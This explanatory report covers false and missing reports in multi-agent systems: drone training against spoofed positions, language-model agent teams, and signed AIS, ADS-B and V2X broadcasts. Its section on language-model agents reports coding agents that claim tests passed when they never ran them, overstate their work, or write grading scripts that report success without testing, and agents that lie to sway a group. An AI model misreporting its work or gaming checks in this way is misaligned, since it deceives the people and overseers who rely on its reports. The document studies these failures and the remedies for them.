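Here $S$ is the true picture, $\kappa$ contains the limit on each error, and $V$ is the drone's estimate of its future score. The formula moves each number in $S$ as far as $\kappa$ allows in the direction that lowers $V$.

The adversary chooses the false picture that looks most dangerous to the drone. It wouldn't choose a lie that made a real conflict look harmless, because that would raise the estimated score. The training may therefore prepare drones better for false alarms than for hidden dangers.

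The drones first train with true positions, then with some false ones mixed in. In the second stage, they lose points for deciding differently when given false positions than when given the true ones, and for drifting from what they learned in the first stage. Both penalties matter, and without the one for drifting, near-collisions were common even when every position was true.

The team also proves a limit on how much score the drones lose on average:

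$$\text{expected loss} \le \frac{\gamma R}{1 - \gamma}\, Q_{\max} \sqrt{2B}$$

$B$ measures how much the drone's choices differ between the true and false pictures, $Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the future score, and $\gamma$ is the weight given to each later second, set at 0.99. With $R = 0.35$, the limit is about $35\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$. No loss can exceed $2\,Q_{\max}$, so the formula is informative only if $B$ is below about 0.0017, where the drone's choices are almost identical in both pictures. The formula also limits only the loss of score, not the number of collisions.

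In 100 simulated episodes at each level of corruption, drones with the robust training had almost no near-collisions (passes within 100 metres) until about 35% of the pictures were false. For drones with ordinary training, the threshold was about 25%. When 95% of the pictures were false, the robustly trained drones had roughly 5 near-collisions per episode, compared with 18 for the others. The robust training clearly helps, although Zongo and colleagues didn't compare it with other robust methods, such as training with random position errors.

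The 35% figure depends heavily on the errors being intermittent. Each second's picture is true or false independently of the last, so at 35% a run of false pictures lasts 1.5 seconds on average. A slow spoofing drift has no true pictures in between, and the error can eventually far exceed 60 metres. Zongo and colleagues say their model doesn't cover this kind of attack, and they expect the benefit of their training to shrink as an attack becomes more persistent. Their adversary also doesn't adapt to the drones' new policy, because it uses score estimates from the first stage of training.

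## Do teams of language-model agents notice a teammate's false report?

Unlike drones with learned policies, language-model agents send each other ordinary text, so they can question a doubtful report or look for evidence. In experiments, teams usually notice when a teammate's message doesn't arrive, but they are much worse at noticing a believable false one. In a 2026 test of three recent models, one liar among five agents cut the share of groups that found the truth from 72.5% to 14.2%. Reviewer agents help, but mainly when they can inspect the work as well as the report.

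### "All tests pass"

In a typical team, a planning agent splits up a job and gives each part to another agent, which works in its own session. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a coding system in which the planner gets back only a final report, without the commands the other agent ran or their output. The planner is instructed to verify important details before relying on them.

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a function that calculates due dates. It edits the function and reports that all 40 tests pass, but it never ran them, and the function still fails in leap years. Several later steps depend on that report:

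- A reviewing agent reads the summary and approves the change.
- The planner marks the task as finished and asks another agent to build invoices on top of the function.
- A release agent publishes the code, because its only condition is that the tests pass.

When an invoice comes out wrong, the team will probably search the invoice code first, because its records list the date function as tested.

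False reports are common in real work, though agents don't usually invent a whole test run. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports that coding agents gave to developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. It also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing something real. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong place, so the requested update never happened.

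Agents also fail to report work they skipped. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 68% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. Both studies examined agents' reports on their own work, and neither tested whether a teammate would notice that a report was misleading.

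### Chains, hierarchies and open discussion

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six multi-agent systems. The teams had two to five members, so the faulty agent made up 20% to 50% of its team. The researchers either rewrote an agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages. The teams worked on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging texts, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both long superseded.

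Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, kept every agent honest and instead lost, delayed, shortened or altered a message between agents. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models on 100 web, office and programming tasks. The two studies disagree about hierarchies:

| Structure | Huang and colleagues: average loss of score with one faulty agent | Zhou and colleagues: tasks completed despite a message fault |
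|---|---|---|
| Chain, where each agent passes its output to the next | 23.7 points | 3.3% |
| Hierarchy, with one agent above the others | 5.5 points | 3.2% |
| "Flat" team | 10.5 points | 53.0% |

The results probably disagree because the final agent can compare answers in one study but not in the other. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, several agents attempt the same subtask and the agent at the top compares their answers. In Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy, a supervisor depends on a single worker.

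The studies also define "flat" differently. Huang and colleagues use it for teams in which all the agents talk to each other, while Zhou and colleagues use it for a chain with an extra route that carries the worker's evidence directly to the agent making the final decision. Zhou and colleagues damaged messages only on the main route, so the extra route still delivered good evidence. When they instead dropped the original request to the worker, before the routes split, the extra route made almost no difference.

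A second source of information therefore seems to matter more than how the team is organized. It also mattered more than the choice of model in Zhou and colleagues' tests, where adding a second source rescued 19–27% of failed runs and switching models rescued at most 4.5%.

The sizes of these effects are less certain. Huang and colleagues tested only two systems per structure, and their conclusion lists losses of 9% and 12% for hierarchies instead of 5.5%. Zhou and colleagues sometimes counted a correct answer as a failure because the expected evidence was missing, which lowered the success rates they reported.

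In a hierarchy, faults also do more harm when they occur in the agent at the top. Huang and colleagues found that making the agent that assigns the work faulty hurt the team's performance more than making the agent that carries it out faulty. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports that an error inserted at the central agent of a team built with LangGraph, a common software framework, spread to the whole system every time.

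### Missing messages and false ones

Zhou and colleagues also recorded whether failed runs showed any immediate sign of trouble. All of them did when the evidence never arrived or arrived too late. When the message was readable but part of the evidence was missing, 76% of failures showed no immediate sign. In one run, the agent assigned to verify a message accepted it even though it lacked three required pieces of evidence.

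Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, compared silence with lying more directly. Five agents each saw part of a story in which characters move an object around, and had to work out where the object ended up. They gave their evidence, then held three rounds of open discussion. One of the five knew the answer and lied about it in half of the runs. A run counted as a success if at least three of the other four agents chose the right place.

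All three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5) did much worse when a teammate lied. About half of the failed groups agreed on the liar's answer, and the rest reached no agreement. Each group also heard from one honest witness to the object's last move, but its members accepted the liar's account much more often than the witness's.

With GPT-5.5, the researchers then had this agent make one report and leave before the discussion:

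| The agent's report | Groups that found the truth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% |
| False | 31% |

So the group could manage without the missing evidence, but one false report did lasting damage because honest agents kept repeating it, even though its author wasn't there to defend it.

However, the test is hard on the honest agents. In some stories, the liar invents one more move at the end, and the others may have seen nothing that contradicts it. "Unknown" might then be a reasonable answer, but Yan and colleagues count it as a failure. They also ran the models with little or no extra reasoning, so the same models might do better with more.

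Agents can also fail to agree when nobody lies. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could settle on any one of the numbers they started with. Every agent could see every proposal, and none had a reason to prefer one number over another. With no liars, only 42% of groups succeeded within 50 rounds. The success rate was 67% for Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, and 16% for Qwen3-8B. Simply warning Qwen3-14B agents that liars might be present lowered their success rate from 75% to 59%.

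Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to eight honest agents, making up 11–33% of the group. Even one liar greatly reduced success. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid result. One liar among nine is well within what classical algorithms can tolerate, but those algorithms assume that honest members follow a fixed rule. These agents had only a general instruction to look at what most others proposed and help reach agreement. Both models are small and now superseded, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models.

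### Adding a reviewer

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. The "Challenger" is an instruction telling every agent to question the messages it receives. The "Inspector" is an additional agent that reads every message and corrects mistakes. These are the programming scores, out of 100, for a chain of three agents:

| Condition | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
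| No faults | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Faulty agent | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Mistakes inserted into messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

With both remedies, the team recovered 96% of the performance it had lost because of the faulty agent. But these were short programming problems, and the messages contained the program itself, so a reviewer could find the mistake by reading the code. A reviewer that receives only "all 40 tests pass" can't check the work this way. The researchers also did not test a faulty Inspector.

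A confident statement can mislead a reviewer even when the reviewer can see the evidence. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, an agent spotted a bug in a short program but approved the code after someone wrote in a comment on the faulty line that the bug had been corrected. Comments like this misled all six systems. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) similarly found that models judging whether another agent has finished its task treat confident wording as evidence of success.

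Reviews often fail without any deliberate interference. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) counts failures in MAST-Data, a public collection of 1,642 records from seven multi-agent systems. Annotators marked a failure to check the work properly in 55% of the records.

Reviewers who hadn't seen any of the events were of limited help in Yan and colleagues' experiment. When three reviewers read the discussion afterwards, they reached a wrong majority in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the original participants, but they found the truth no more often. When the reviewers joined the discussion, wrong majorities fell by 90%, but right majorities also became less common. Such reviewers are still useful if the team can respond to uncertainty by gathering more evidence.

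### Why extra votes add little

Another remedy is to ask several agents and take the majority answer. This works well when their mistakes are independent, but copies of one model have the same training and tend to misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. If they all read the same false report, they also start from the same bad evidence.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a group of $N$ agents is worth:

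$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N - 1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' votes. If $\rho$ is 0.5, five agents count as 1.7 independent votes, and a hundred count as just under two.

More votes can even make the result worse. Suppose each copy has a 40% chance of getting a particular question right, and the rest all give the same wrong answer. A majority vote among three copies is right 35% of the time, and among eleven only 25%.

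Using different models helps less than one might hope because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make especially similar mistakes when they come from the same developer or when they are accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, while the best single model scored 91%. At least one model was right on 98% of the questions, so the correct answer was sometimes outvoted.

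### Checking the work itself

If a coding agent reports that 40 tests pass, another agent can check by running them. The result depends on the code, not on how much the second agent trusts the first or how similar the two models are.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar benefit from collecting evidence again. In one set of tasks, teams completed 33% of runs when a message contained altered evidence. They completed 78%, the same as with no fault, when a check rejected the altered evidence and fetched a fresh copy from the source. Forwarding another copy of the altered message didn't help. In runs without faults, fetching evidence only after a failed check took 13–15% fewer requests than fetching it every time.

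A single check can miss a fault that keeps coming back. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents had to repair a database while a hidden process broke it again about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that the fault was fixed. Each of these agents had tested the database, and the test had passed because it ran in the brief interval before the database broke again. Separate checks of the outcome caught all 11 false reports.

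Rerunning tests also helps only if the tests can detect whether the code works. *K2-Horizon* describes agents that had to write both a programming task and the script that graded it, and often wrote a script that reported success without running any tests. The developers added a reviewer to check that the script used a real testing tool and gave different results before and after the fix. In our example, the 40 tests should fail on the old date function and pass on the new one. If they pass on both, they don't show that the agent fixed anything.

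When rerunning the work would be too slow or expensive, a reviewer can compare the report with a log of what the agent did. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, a current frontier model, both the reports and the logs. It caught 60% of the unfaithful claims when simply asked to find them. When also given a guide to common kinds of false claim, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. This is the best evidence here on what a current model can detect, although the reviewer had far more information than a teammate usually gets.

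The log also has to be genuine. *PCM* (2026) points out that if an agent writes its own log of what its tools returned, the log is just another claim by the agent. It proposes that a service outside the agent's control should run the tools and keep the log.

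## Would compulsory and signed broadcasts solve the problem?

An ordinary AIS message proves little, like a log that an agent writes about itself, because anyone with a transmitter can compose one in a ship's name. Governments and engineers have two main remedies, compulsory broadcasting and signed messages. Together these would remove many ghosts and much of the deliberate silence. They would do little to stop a ship from reporting a false position, and compulsory broadcasting could make lying more common.

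| Remedy | Silence | Honest error | Falsified report | Ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed messages | No help | No help, since the ship signs the wrong position | Helps prove afterwards who lied | Stops senders who have no valid key |
| Authenticated satellite signals | No help | Stop many counterfeit signals, but not delayed copies of real ones | No help | No help |
| Duty to broadcast | Reduces deliberate silence, but not faults or jamming | No help | May increase it | No help |

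### Signing AIS

Signing is most valuable for virtual buoys. A coastal authority can mark a hazard by sending an AIS message that puts a buoy on ships' displays where none is floating. Radar can't expose a false virtual buoy, because a genuine one gives no echo either. The crew therefore needs proof that the message came from the authority.

An authority can prove that it sent a message with a digital signature, which it computes from the message and a private key that only it holds. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Gareth Wimpenny describes how this works for a virtual buoy in an article for IALA, the international body for lighthouses and other aids to navigation. A shore station sends the ordinary AIS message, then sends the signature on a separate channel. The lighthouse authorities of the UK and Ireland developed the system so that old AIS sets can still show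 the buoy, although they can't check the signature.

The separate channel belongs to VDES, a newer maritime radio system that includes AIS and adds data capacity. IALA's *Report on the Seminar on VDES* (2025) says VDES can provide authentication, but the guidelines it refers to were still to come. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, decided in May 2026 to accept VDES in place of AIS. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the change should take effect on 1 January 2028.

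The extra capacity matters because signatures are long. A common type has 512 bits, while an AIS time slot holds 256 bits in total, so a signature sent over AIS would need three more slots. The two AIS channels have 4,500 slots a minute, enough for 450 ships in range of each other if each reports every six seconds. If every report carried a signature, there would be room for only 112 ships. Signing every tenth report would leave room for 346, but a receiver might then wait a minute for a signature, while a ship at 20 knots travels about 600 metres.

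*A Pragmatic Approach to VDES Authentication* proposes a cheaper method, called TESLA, for busy channels. The sender prepares a chain of secret keys in which each key gives the one before it through a function that nobody can practically reverse:

$$K_{i-1} = h(K_i)$$

The sender publishes $K_0$ with a signature. Each message then carries a short tag computed with the next key, which the sender reveals a little later. Receivers apply $h$ repeatedly to check that the key leads back to $K_0$, then use the key to check the tag. By the time a forger learns the key, receivers no longer accept new messages that use it. This saves bandwidth, but it delays the check and requires receivers to have roughly the right time. Ships usually take the time from GNSS, so a ship would need a second clock in case GNSS is spoofed.

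Managing the keys may be harder than sending the signatures. Someone has to confirm that a key belongs to a particular ship, replace it when the ship changes its name or flag, and cancel it if it is stolen. *An outline of an international public key infrastructure for the maritime sector* (Rødseth, 2024) sketches a system for shipping. *AIS Authentication Using Certificateless Cryptography* (Rousselot, Cuppens and Bouakkaz) proposes an alternative. In certificateless schemes, a central body supplies part of each private key and the user adds the rest, so users don't need to exchange certificates and the central body can't sign for them.

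Old equipment is the other difficulty. DNV, which classifies ships, notes in its summary *IMO MSC 111* that carrying VDES is voluntary, so for years an unsigned report could come from a ghost or from an honest ship with old equipment. A crew can't safely ignore it, so an attacker could leave the signature out. Signing virtual buoys avoids much of this problem, because a few authorities send them and could sign them all.

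### Aircraft and cars

The same calculation gives a worse result for ADS-B. Each message has 112 bits, of which 56 carry data such as position, so a 512-bit signature would fill ten more messages on an already crowded frequency. Researchers have proposed TESLA for ADS-B too, but the broadcasts that aircraft must send today are unsigned. A signature on a transponder reply also wouldn't show that the transponder waited the standard time before replying, so it couldn't by itself protect the range that TCAS measures.

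Cars are further ahead, because V2X standards have included signing from the start. A signature takes 64 bytes, more than the basic content of the message, but V2X radios have enough capacity for it. Privacy is the harder problem, since a car that always used the same key would be easy to track. In the American design, a car therefore gets about 20 short-lived certificates a week and switches between them every few minutes.

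Those spare identities help a Sybil attacker. If all 20 certificates are valid at once, one dishonest car could pose as 20 cars, each with a genuine signature. Giving out one certificate at a time would prevent this, but it would make cars easier to track, or leave them without a valid certificate if they couldn't connect to collect the next one.

A certified car can still send false reports about what it detects, so the standards add misbehaviour reporting. A car that receives an implausible message, such as one placing a car inside another, sends it to a central authority as evidence. The American design splits the information that links a car's certificates between two organisations, so neither can track the car alone. If the authority decides a car is misbehaving, it can add it to a published list, and other cars then reject all of that car's certificates. In Europe, the authorities instead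 stop issuing new certificates to the car, so it can keep sending false reports until the certificates it already has run out.

Expelling dishonest cars should limit how long a liar can operate, but it won't protect the first victims. It also depends on good evidence, because a car whose position signal is spoofed sends the same implausible positions as a dishonest one. Two of the defences for collaborative perception flagged more than a fifth of honest partners, so an authority that acted on such flags alone would expel many honest cars.

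### Authenticating the satellite signal

A ship or car can avoid some honest errors by checking that its satellite signals are genuine. Galileo, the European system, has offered this since July 2025 through a free service called OSNMA. Each satellite can send only 20 bits a second for this service, so a full signature would take 26 seconds. Galileo instead uses TESLA, which sends short tags and then releases the keys for checking them about 30 seconds later.

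OSNMA proves that the navigation data came from Galileo. This blocks a spoofer who invents the data, but a receiver also uses each signal's arrival time to compute its position. If someone records a genuine signal and sends it again, its tags remain valid but it arrives late, and a delay of one microsecond changes the measured distance by 300 metres. Receivers therefore still need other checks, using for example a good clock, inertial sensors or several antennas.

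Adoption is a bigger obstacle for ships. Most position sensors connected to AIS use GPS, whose ordinary civil signals carry no authentication tags. Owners would have to fit receivers that use Galileo and check its tags. Authentication doesn't help against jamming, but a receiver that rejects a false signal could report that it has no position, which is much safer than reporting a wrong one.

### Who must broadcast at sea?

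The amended AIS rule in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) keeps the existing tonnage limits and allows VDES as an alternative. Ships must also have the equipment tested every year, including its identity settings, sensor connections and radio. A similar test would probably have found the fault that kept the Army helicopter in the Washington collision from broadcasting for almost two years.

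Ships that carry AIS must normally keep it on, although warships have no duty to broadcast. IMO's guidelines let a master switch it off if he or she believes that broadcasting would endanger the ship, for example where pirates may attack. The master should record the reason in the logbook and switch AIS on again once the danger has passed. In areas where ships must report to the authorities, the master should also tell them that AIS is off, unless that would increase the danger. Letting masters switch AIS off for safety is reasonable, but a logbook entry doesn't help nearby ships, which no longer receive the ship's broadcasts.

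Autonomous ships are not subject to a stricter AIS rule than other ships. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* has applied since 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary and covers only cargo ships. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. Under the current code, autonomous ships should follow the collision regulations and the ordinary navigation rules, including the AIS rule. Their navigation software should also maintain "adequate situational awareness" and predict how the situation will develop.

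The code's navigation chapter sets goals but doesn't tell designers which sensors to use or how to check AIS against them. The Genoa planner, which took other ships' positions from AIS alone, would arguably violate the collision regulations anyway, because they require a lookout by all available means. But much still depends on the judgment of whoever approves the ship. It would be useful to add a test with ships that don't broadcast and broadcasts for ships that don't exist before the code becomes mandatory.

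### The US bills on ADS-B

The NTSB had recommended ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). After the Washington collision it repeated the recommendation and asked for alerts that the crew can hear. Two competing bills followed:

| | ROTOR Act | ALERT Act, as introduced | ALERT Act, as passed by the House |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B In on civil aircraft | Wherever ADS-B Out is compulsory | Equipment "capable" of receiving, with limits by aircraft and airspace | Wherever ADS-B Out is compulsory |
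| Military aircraft | Narrows the exemption from broadcasting | Left out of the rule on helicopter collision avoidance | Collision-prevention equipment by 2031, with exceptions including fighters and bombers |
| Result | Passed the Senate in December 2025; failed in the House in February 2026 | Opposed by the NTSB | Passed 396–10 in April 2026 |

The House voted 264 to 133 for ROTOR, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure. FOX 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?* reports that the Pentagon had withdrawn its support just before the vote, citing cost and "operational security risks". In AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act*, Representative Sam Graves objects that the bill addressed too few of the NTSB's recommendations and tied aviation to one technology.

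The NTSB criticised several parts of the first version of ALERT. The bill required a receiver "capable" of using ADS-B In, but such a receiver might never be switched on. In much of the airspace, the requirement covered only turbine-powered aircraft, although piston aircraft fly there too. The bill also left the details to a committee and required the final rule to incorporate the committee's recommendations. The NTSB's investigators thought this section would seriously harm efforts to introduce ADS-B In.

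The House then amended the bill, and the NTSB said the required actions would address its recommendations once completed, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. Victims' families still objected that some of the equipment wasn't ready to install and that operators would therefore ask for waivers.

On 17 November 2026, leaders of the House and Senate transport committees agreed in principle that civil aircraft with ADS-B Out must also carry ADS-B In. They had not settled the rules for military aircraft, and both chambers still had to pass a final bill (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*).

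The military rules matter because ADS-B In can't detect an aircraft that doesn't broadcast. However, the secrecy argument applies only to broadcasting, since receiving doesn't reveal an aircraft's position. A military helicopter could keep its position secret and still get a warning about an airliner. This protects less well than having both aircraft broadcast, because only the helicopter's crew gets the warning, but cost is the only Pentagon objection that clearly applies to a receiver alone.

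Exceptions can also undo a mandate. In AVweb's *NTSB Warns Congress Over DCA Airspace Provision*, Homendy objects to a clause in a defence bill that required military helicopters near Washington to provide warnings compatible with TCAS. The military could waive even this requirement for national security if the Secretary of Transportation agreed. She also points out that TCAS suppresses its instructions at low altitude, so the clause would have allowed conditions much like those before the collision.

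### Should a silent aircraft give way to a drone?

In August 2025, the FAA proposed a different incentive for crewed aircraft to broadcast. Its draft rule, Part 108, covers drones that fly beyond their operator's sight, usually below 400 feet. These drones would have to give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast with ADS-B Out or an approved portable device. Crewed aircraft that don't broadcast this way would have to give way to the drones.

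Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) lists the exceptions. The drone would still have to give way in Class B and C airspace, which surrounds busier airports, over the most densely populated areas, and to aircraft taking off or landing.

The case for the rule is that small drones can detect a broadcast much more easily than they can detect a silent aircraft, which AirTrack's cameras tracked reliably only to 700 metres. A pilot could keep priority fairly cheaply by carrying a portable transmitter.

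But pilots can give way only to drones they can see. From a kilometre away, a drone two metres across looks less than a quarter as wide as the full Moon, and at a closing speed of 180 knots it would arrive in 11 seconds. The pilots required to avoid it would therefore often be unable to. Many commenters also argued that different rules in different places would confuse people.

The rule could fail more dangerously when a transmitter breaks without the pilot noticing. The pilot expects the drone to give way, but the drone receives no broadcast, so neither turns. A ghost would force drones to make way for an aircraft that doesn't exist. If the FAA keeps the rule, drones should still try to avoid any aircraft they detect, even when the drone has priority.

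More than half of the original comments concerned right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*, and the FAA asked for more comments in January 2026. In July a transport department official said the final rule would be very close to what was already public (FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*). By early December the White House was still reviewing the rule, which the FAA had to publish by 7 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. It was therefore still unknown whether the final rule would keep the right-of-way change.

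### Reasons to stay silent

Some crews stop broadcasting to hide illegal activity, such as fishing where they have no licence or carrying oil for a sanctioned country. But a fishing crew may want to hide a good fishing ground from competitors. A merchant ship may hide from pirates, though other ships then have more trouble avoiding it. Navies don't want to reveal where their ships and aircraft are.

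Private pilots worry about how else their ADS-B data might be used. The House's ALERT Act would limit its use to safety and airspace efficiency. In AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* (2026), the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association argues that this limit removes a reason for pilots to avoid using the equipment. That seems right, and the limit would probably reduce safety less than exempting pilots from broadcasting would.

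Cryptography can help with some of these motives. *Secure AIS with Identity-Based Authentication and Encryption* (Goudosis and Katsikas) proposes signed AIS messages that can also be anonymous or encrypted when necessary. An anonymous message still lets other ships avoid a collision, but pirates can use the position too. Encryption hides the position from pirates, but also from any nearby ship without the key.

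### Is silence bad news?

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument in 1981 for treating silence as a sign of guilt. Suppose every fishing vessel has a score from 0 to 100 for how lawfully it fishes, with all scores equally common, and can prove its score by broadcasting its track. If a port assumes that silent vessels score 50 on average, every vessel above 50 will broadcast. The remaining silent vessels then average 25, so those above 25 broadcast too. This continues until every vessel has a reason to broadcast except the very worst, which gain nothing by it.

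The argument holds only if broadcasts are free and impossible to fake, and the port knows that every vessel could broadcast and has no innocent reason not to. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails when some people have nothing they can disclose, because those with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

Let $p$ be the fraction of vessels that can't broadcast or have an innocent reason for silence, and suppose their scores are spread like everyone else's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the other vessels stay silent if their score is below some threshold $t$. A vessel exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so $t$ must equal the average score of all silent vessels:

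$$t = \frac{\frac{1}{2}p + \frac{1}{2}(1-p)t^2}{p + (1-p)t} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\sqrt{p}}{1+\sqrt{p}}$$

The share of vessels that stay silent is then $\sqrt{p}$, and the share of silent vessels that are innocent is also $\sqrt{p}$. If a quarter of vessels have an innocent reason for silence, half the fleet is silent and half of the silent vessels are innocent. If only 1% do, a tenth of the fleet is silent and nine in ten of the silent vessels are hiding a bad score.

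Silence is worth investigating, but it is weaker evidence of wrongdoing when many honest vessels are also silent. At sea many are, because many small boats carry no AIS and reception is poor in some areas. Cheap transmitters for small boats would help inspectors by making honest vessels visible and the remaining silence more suspicious. Similarly, an unsigned message will be weak evidence of wrongdoing until nearly every honest ship can sign.

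The weakest assumption is that nobody can fake a broadcast. If a port punishes silence, a vessel with something to hide can broadcast a false track instead, as the sanctioned tanker *Hyperion* apparently did. A false track may be worse for everyone else than silence, since one lying taxi destabilised a fleet that could have managed without its reports. Signing wouldn't stop this, so a port that penalises silence also needs to compare broadcasts with radar or satellite images.
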